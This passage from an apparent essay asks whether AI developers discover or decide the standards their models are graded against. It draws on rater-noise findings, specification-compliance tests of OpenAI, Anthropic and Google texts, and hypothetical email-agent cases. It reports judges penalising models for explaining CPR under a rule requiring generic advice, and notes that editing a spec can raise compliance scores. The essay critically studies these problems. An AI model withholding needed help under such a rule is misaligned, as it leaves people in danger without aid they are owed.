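so someone who gives an idea 4 in May and 8 in June may not have changed their mind. The importance that the researchers gave to qualities such as originality and clarity showed no significant change.

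Despite the paper's title, these results are better evidence of noise than of drift. They support the discovery view a little, because they suggest that people can apply fairly steady priorities inconsistently. But they don't show that the idea had a true score, because people's answers would also vary if they had no settled opinion and made one up each time.

The noise affects what developers can conclude from people's ratings. Zhang and colleagues fitted an automatic judge to the first ratings and used it to choose new AI-generated ideas. The new ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the old ones, but the idea repeated unchanged rose by 0.44, so the net change was about −0.16, with a range from −0.77 to 0.45. The judge may have helped slightly or not at all, and without the repeated idea there would have been no reason to doubt the 0.29-point improvement.

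An experiment could test more directly whether graders discover a standard or decide on one. Researchers could randomly split graders into two groups, show each group different outputs, and then show both groups all the outputs. The groups' criteria should grow more alike if graders are discovering a standard, but stay different if the outputs they saw first shape what they want. Szymanski and colleagues found that people's criteria became more alike after they had read the answers, but everyone in a field had read the same answers, so either view can explain the result.

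If a developer revises a test because it has discovered that the old criteria were wrong, the old scores were wrong too, and models that passed may need another look. If it has instead decided that it wants something new, the old scores were accurate for what it wanted at the time. In either case, a chart that joins old and new scores would be misleading.

### Writing the target down first

A behaviour specification falls between the two views. The developer decides in advance how its model should behave in some cases and publishes those decisions, so the model can be wrong by the developer's own account even if testers like what it does. The developer fills the remaining gaps as cases come up. Guo and Wolfe describe OpenAI's Model Spec both as a "north star" for the company's systems and as a living document that changes when OpenAI finds new cases that need a rule.

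Many of the Model Spec's rules require judgement. In the 2025 version that Ahmed and colleagues studied, the model should "typically" keep refusals to a sentence and should never be "preachy". In an emergency, it should try to prevent harm without "overstepping".

Anthropic's current constitution for Claude leaves more undecided. It sets a few absolute prohibitions, but Anthropic generally prefers cultivating good values and judgement to imposing strict rules. Where the text needs interpreting, Anthropic wants Claude to choose the reading that makes the document most coherent. This implies that a question can have an answer before anyone at Anthropic has considered it, as the discovery view requires. But two readings may be equally coherent, in which case someone has to choose between them.

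Ahmed and colleagues turned three such texts into tests: OpenAI's Model Spec, Anthropic's 2023 constitution and a 2022 set of rules for Sparrow, a Google chatbot. They used GPT-4.1 to generate situations in which each statement would matter and to write prompts for them. They kept 20 prompts per statement, for a total of 2,360 prompts covering 118 statements. They then ran the prompts on 16 models from six companies and used language models to judge whether each response complied.

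Their main measure is a minimum standard: a company's model should satisfy the company's text when the company's own model is the judge.

| Company | Statements | Prompts | Responses judged to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49 | 980 | 82% |
| OpenAI | 46 | 920 | 76% |
| Google | 23 | 460 | 64% |

These figures don't show which company's models behave best, because each company's models had to follow a different text. They also don't show how often the models break their rules in real use, since the researchers chose prompts that would produce a mixture of good and bad responses. The models are from 2025 or earlier, and their scores aren't comparable with those on OpenAI's own benchmark, which uses different prompts and grading.

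It is harder to say how often graders disagree about what a text requires. Ahmed and colleagues also averaged the verdicts of three judges, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and got results close to those in the table. But close averages can hide a lot of disagreement. If two judges each passed 80% of responses but rejected entirely different ones, they would disagree about 40% of the responses. Judges could also agree and still misunderstand the text, as one of the statements shows.

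That statement, on preventing imminent harm, directs the model to admit its lack of expertise and offer only generic advice. Most models scored badly on it. When Ahmed and colleagues read the judges' explanations, they found that models lost marks for trying to prevent harm. In one case, the judges marked responses as non-compliant for explaining how to perform CPR.

Ahmed and colleagues blame the wording of the statement and the judges' narrow reading of it. The case supports the discovery view. OpenAI surely didn't want its models to withhold CPR instructions from someone standing over a dying person, and it didn't need to see the test results to form that wish. The statement poorly described what OpenAI already wanted, and a developer that trained its models to score well on it would have made them worse.

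Other changes to a specification look more like decisions. Ahmed and colleagues found that OpenAI's models did relatively well at presenting varied political opinions, and suggest this may be because OpenAI had revised the Model Spec to embrace "intellectual freedom". A company may make such a change because it now wants something different, without thinking that the old text misdescribed what it wanted before.

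A developer can also raise its compliance score by editing the text. If OpenAI deleted the sentence about generic advice, models that explain CPR would start to comply without having changed. On the discovery view, the models were already behaving well and the edit corrects the score. But deleting a good rule that a model kept breaking would also raise its score. Anyone reading a compliance score therefore needs to know what changed in both the text and the model, and why.

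### A case nobody has imagined

Suppose two models, A and B, pass every test their developer has and please everyone who tries them. Because of underspecification, they can still behave differently in some situation. Suppose also that nobody at the company has imagined that situation.

A user gives a model access to their email and asks it to send a resignation letter on Friday at nine. At ten to nine, the employer writes to all staff offering a year's pay to anyone who agrees to leave, except those who have already resigned. Model A sends the letter on time, while Model B holds it and asks the user what to do.

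Defenders of discovery will say that A was already wrong on Thursday, before the email existed, because it was going to cost this user a year's pay. The decision view would be hard to defend if it implied that A does nothing wrong until somebody at the company considers the case, because the user loses the money either way. Its defenders can reply that the developer had already decided that its model should serve what users are trying to achieve, and that this covers the case. The reply is fair, since the decision view is only that developers *partly* settle the target by looking at outputs. But anyone who gives it has to accept that earlier decisions settle a lot about cases nobody has considered.

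Now suppose the employer made no offer. In January the user told the model, "I always lose my nerve, so don't let me back out of this." On Thursday night they ask it to cancel the letter. Model A cancels it at once. Model B reminds them of what they said in January, asks if they are sure, and cancels it when they say yes.

Defenders of discovery can say that the two replies are equally good, in which case neither model is wrong. If they think one is better, they have to say what makes it better. It could be the reply's effect on such users, and a large enough study might find that more of them are glad of the reminder than resent it. But that wouldn't settle how to weigh being glad later against being obeyed now. It could instead be that the developer would prefer that reply after careful thought. That works only if careful thought always leads to the same answer, and people whose criteria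 depend on the outputs they have read might prefer whichever reply they saw first.

People who think the developer's decision fixes the target will say that neither model is wrong yet. They have to accept that once the developer chooses, one model becomes wrong without having changed, and that two companies with the same specification could choose differently and both be right. Neither consequence is very strange. When a newspaper adopts a new spelling, its writers who use the old one become wrong, while rival newspapers may keep it.

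The decision view is more plausible than the discovery view about Thursday night, but less plausible about the offer of a year's pay. A developer that accepts the decision view can always decide, after seeing its model's behaviour, that it wanted that behaviour, and then no model could fail. The developer could reduce this risk by having people choose between the two replies, and write down their reasons, before they learn which one its model gives.
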